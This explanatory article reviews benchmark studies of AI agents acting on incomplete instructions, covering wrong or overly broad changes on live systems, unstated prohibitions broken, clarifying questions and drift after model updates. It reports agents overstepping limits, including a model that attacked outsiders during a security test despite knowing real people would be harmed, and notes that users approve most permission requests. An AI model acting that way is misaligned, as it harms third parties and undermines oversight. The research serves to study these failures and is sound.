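| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |

In many runs the agent took no action because it asked a question or stopped for some other reason. When agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. DeepSeek-v4 had the most safe successes and the most faults because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked. A test that counted only completed tasks would have made it look best.

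The next table covers only the runs in which an agent acted. Each entry goes from the clearest level of an axis to the vaguest, or from the contained system to the live one.

| What the instruction varied | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9 → 8.6 | 9.6 → 75.1 | 31.4 → 87.0 |
| Action | 50.9 → 29.4 | 31.9 → 50.4 | 47.3 → 66.3 |
| Possible damage | 42.4 → 43.0 | 37.3 → 37.6 | 54.9 → 54.3 |

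Vague targets did by far the most harm. When an instruction fits several objects equally well, an agent can only pick the right one by luck, so the low rate of safe success is unsurprising. Agents could have avoided mistakes by not acting, but they still acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets, not much less than the 70.9% with exact ones. Vague wording about the action mattered less, because a precisely named target often makes clear what the user wants.

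### Warnings about damage

Information about possible damage should change what an agent does with an unclear request. Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, a mistake costs L, and a question costs c and always gets the right answer. Asking is then better than guessing if

$$p\,L>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{L}$$

If a question takes up €2 of the developer's time and a mistake in the test system costs €20, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a mistake in the live system costs €20,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%.

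The agents in UnderSpecBench showed almost no such caution. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on live ones, and refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked slightly more often on live systems, in 47.1% of runs compared with 42.0% on contained ones. An agent should carry out a clear command even on a live system, but that can't explain this result, because only one instruction in sixteen was fully clear about both the action and the target.

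The result warrants some caution. The warning was only in the wording, so an agent that inspected its surroundings would have found the same files with or without it. The pooled figures are also weighted towards DeepSeek-v4, which acted most often. All the models were fairly small or cheap, and stronger ones may respond better to warnings.

The kind of system made a much larger difference than the warning. When a task changed a single object, such as a file or a code branch, agents went too far in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the category. The rate was 59.8% for tasks involving software deployment or traffic routing, and 77.2% for those involving capacity, alerts and other shared infrastructure. A change to a shared setting usually affects more than the object the user named, so the same omission can be harmless in one part of a company's software and disruptive in another.

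### Rules that the request doesn't mention

Huang and colleagues tested a wider range of omissions, with more recent models. Their benchmark, AM-Bench, has 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio, setting folder permissions and producing a sales report. Each task has one complete request and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. They ran each request three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total.

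Each run was checked separately for whether the agent finished the task and whether it kept to the constraints in the complete request, including any missing from the version the agent received. The table gives percentages of runs. The last column is an estimate.

| Request | Finished | Kept to the rules | Both | Asked a question | Both, with questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
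| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Without a clear goal, agents seldom finished but also seldom broke a rule. Unclear context, where the right source was ambiguous, increased the agents' text use the most, by about 69% on average, probably because they had to find and compare several candidates. When constraints were missing, agents finished as often as with complete requests, but they broke a rule in every run they finished.

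The agents behaved better than the last row suggests. In one task, the agent must find three possible times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids it to open protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions warn that these expose private data and credentials. The version without constraints drops the warnings and suggests using "any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that opened the packet was doing what the request suggested.

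The agents' restraint depended almost entirely on the wording of the request. They kept to the rules in 98.7% of runs when the request stated them, so the 4.7% doesn't measure disobedience. Someone who has only used an agent with files that everyone may read has had no reason to state such a rule, and may not think to do so when the agent moves to a system with confidential files.

The agents also asked far less about missing constraints than about missing goals. An agent can't get far without a goal, so it has a reason to ask for one, but it can finish the work without noticing that a constraint is missing.

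Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that included a question with the same agent's average result on the complete request. This estimate is generous because it assumes the answer supplies everything missing, and it ignores any rule the agent had already broken. Even so, answers would have raised success by only 3 points when the constraints were missing, compared with 24 points when the goal was missing.

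### Gaps that agents notice

Pu and colleagues tested agents that could ask about missing details. Their system, LHAW, starts with tasks that agents can already complete at least partly. A language model identifies the details in each request, and LHAW removes one or two, favouring those that seem important and hard to guess. Agents then attempt each shortened request several times, which shows whether the missing detail makes them fail every time, makes their results vary, or makes no difference. The benchmark has 285 shortened requests for office work, code repair and online tool use. A second language model plays the user and answers questions only about the removed details.

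The table shows the results for the 100 tasks with online tools. An agent counts as successful if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Complete request | Shortened request | Shortened, with a user to ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
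| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

Pu and colleagues deliberately filled half of this set with requests that agents had always failed, so the drop from the first column to the second doesn't show how much omissions matter in general. The recovery in the third column is more informative. With questions, every model regained 21 to 32 points, but none got back to its original score.

The benefit depended heavily on the kind of work. In code repair, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above what it scored on complete requests. Gemini 3 Flash never asked any in code repair, although it did in half of its attempts with online tools. In office work, which the agents often failed even with complete requests, no model gained more than about 7 points.

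Missing constraints were much easier to recover from in LHAW than in AM-Bench. With online tools, Claude Opus 4.5's success on requests with a missing constraint rose from 36.7% to 77.5% when it could ask questions. But "constraint" means different things in the two benchmarks. In LHAW it usually means a parameter the agent needs to produce any result, such as a budget or the definition of a "top" customer. In AM-Bench it mostly means a prohibition, and the agent can produce a result without knowing it. The same is true of the shop's exception for customers with credit.

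The two benchmarks' results also seem to conflict on whether a vague detail is better than a missing one. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a phrase like "the file" can be especially harmful because agents make a confident wrong guess, whereas deleting the detail may lead them to notice the gap and ask. In AM-Bench, missing information did more harm than ambiguous information.

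The results are compatible if obvious gaps help by prompting questions. AM-Bench's agents asked questions more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous, but got no answers. In the estimate that includes answers, a missing goal does better than an ambiguous one, at 36.6% against 31.6%. Missing context or constraints are still worse than ambiguous ones.

### The same gap with a different model

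An instruction that worked well may stop working after a model update, even if the environment stays the same. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied this with standing instructions for three applications, which explain code, give travel advice and write product descriptions. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each application, such as warning travellers about the weather. Each set of instructions stated only ten of the 20.

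In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models did best on unstated requirements about format (70.7%), such as starting with a summary, and worst on those that apply only in certain situations (22.9%). Developers are also most likely to forget these situational requirements, because the situation may never come up in a few trial conversations. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real developers' instructions without being told, so developers often specify things the model would have done anyway.

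Models met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones when they were updated. Across updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3, the success rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim when the instructions didn't ask for it, even though the developer hadn't changed the instructions.

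Stating every requirement can make models less likely to meet each one. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the instructions. With 19 stated at once, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama 3.3's to 79.7%. If failures were independent, GPT-4o would meet all 19 in about 5% of answers, compared with 78% if it still met each one 98.7% of the time. Real failures probably cluster, so the true figure is likely higher than 5%. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict.

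Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the subset of requirements worth stating. It tried different combinations and tended to drop requirements the model already met. The resulting instructions were more than 40% shorter and raised average accuracy by 3.8%. However, the right subset depends on what the model does without being told, so it may need replacing after an update, and instructions that are just long enough for one model can be too short for another.

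These models are old, and current ones probably handle long lists better. But AM-Bench shows that incomplete requests still affected some models much more than others in 2026. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna had the highest success rates on complete requests, at about 84% and 82%, but came fourth and fifth out of five on incomplete ones, at 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash was almost level with them on complete requests and came first on incomplete ones, at 24.8%. Counting the estimated benefit of each model's questions didn't change this order.

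The harness also mattered. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success on incomplete requests by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6-Sol's by 8.1. A developer who replaces the model or the harness can't assume that the new combination will fill in missing details the same way.

### When a question is worth asking

A clarifying question about an incomplete request can reveal something about the user without helping with the task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, give the example of two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers doesn't help choose between them, but asking when the user has to arrive could.

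They define the value of a question as the improvement it brings over letting the same agent carry on:

$$g_\pi(h,z)=Q^\pi(h,z)-V^\pi(h)$$

Here h is the conversation so far, z is the missing detail and π is the agent's policy. Q is the expected result if the agent asks about z first, and V is the expected result if it simply follows π, which may include asking something later. The value of asking therefore depends on the agent. An agent that guesses well gains little from a question, and one that misuses the answers gains nothing.

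To estimate this value, CLEAT runs the agent several times from the same point in a conversation, both with and without the question, and compares the average results. A small network learns to predict the difference, and the agent learns from the same runs. In use, the finished system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

CLEAT trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tested it on IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and complete requests. The trained agent asked a question about 85.6% of the vague requests. It judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, compared with 65.74% before training and 77.47% for the best rival method. Its accuracy on the complete requests must therefore have been below 83.95%, which means it asked needlessly about more than 16% of them.

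The agent was also better at asking questions than at finding out what was missing. On the vague requests, it recovered 67.58% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On another benchmark with missing information, it resolved everything it needed to in only 34.87% of tasks.

Needless questions can use up turns that the agent needs for the task. Some of CLEAT's tests limited the number of turns, and each question used one. When the researchers chose training questions by how much the answers would reveal instead of how much they would help, success was 3.34 points lower on airline tasks and 2.00 points lower on telecom tasks than with no guidance. They suggest that informative but unhelpful questions may have left too few turns for the work.

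Questions also take up the user's time. In LHAW, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points by asking questions on the tasks with online tools, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. When they described the user as a busy executive, it asked 124 questions in 300 attempts and its average progress score rose by 16.7 points. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. With a user who was waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6, only 2.3 points more for 80 more questions.

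CLEAT doesn't solve this problem, because it penalizes questions only where a benchmark does. Its users were also simulated, and the network that predicts the value of questions can only choose from a short list of missing details that another part of the system supplies. The agent can still ask questions of its own, but at the shop the network couldn't suggest asking about store credit unless store credit was on that list.

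The developer might be more likely to catch the problem if the agent reported what it was about to do. A message such as "This will delete 20,000 accounts, 900 of which have a total of €27,000 in credit" would give the developer the missing detail even if the agent didn't know the rule. The agent would still have to decide that the balances were worth mentioning.

### Failures that more words would not cure

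More detail in an instruction doesn't help if the agent disregards what it already knows. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of an incident in which a model had tried to attack outsiders during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute. In the replays, the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

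Less dramatic failures can also persist when the instruction is more precise. In UnderSpecBench, agents that acted on an exactly named target still went too far in 31.4% of runs, although some of those instructions were vague about the action. Ji and colleagues recommend limits that don't depend on the agent's judgment, such as having the operating system block destructive commands until someone confirms them. The shop could give the agent a database login that can't delete an account with a positive balance. That limit would apply whichever model the shop used and however the developer worded the request.

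Asking a person to confirm actions is a weaker safeguard when the requests are frequent. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but someone who has approved dozens of harmless commands may not read the next one carefully.
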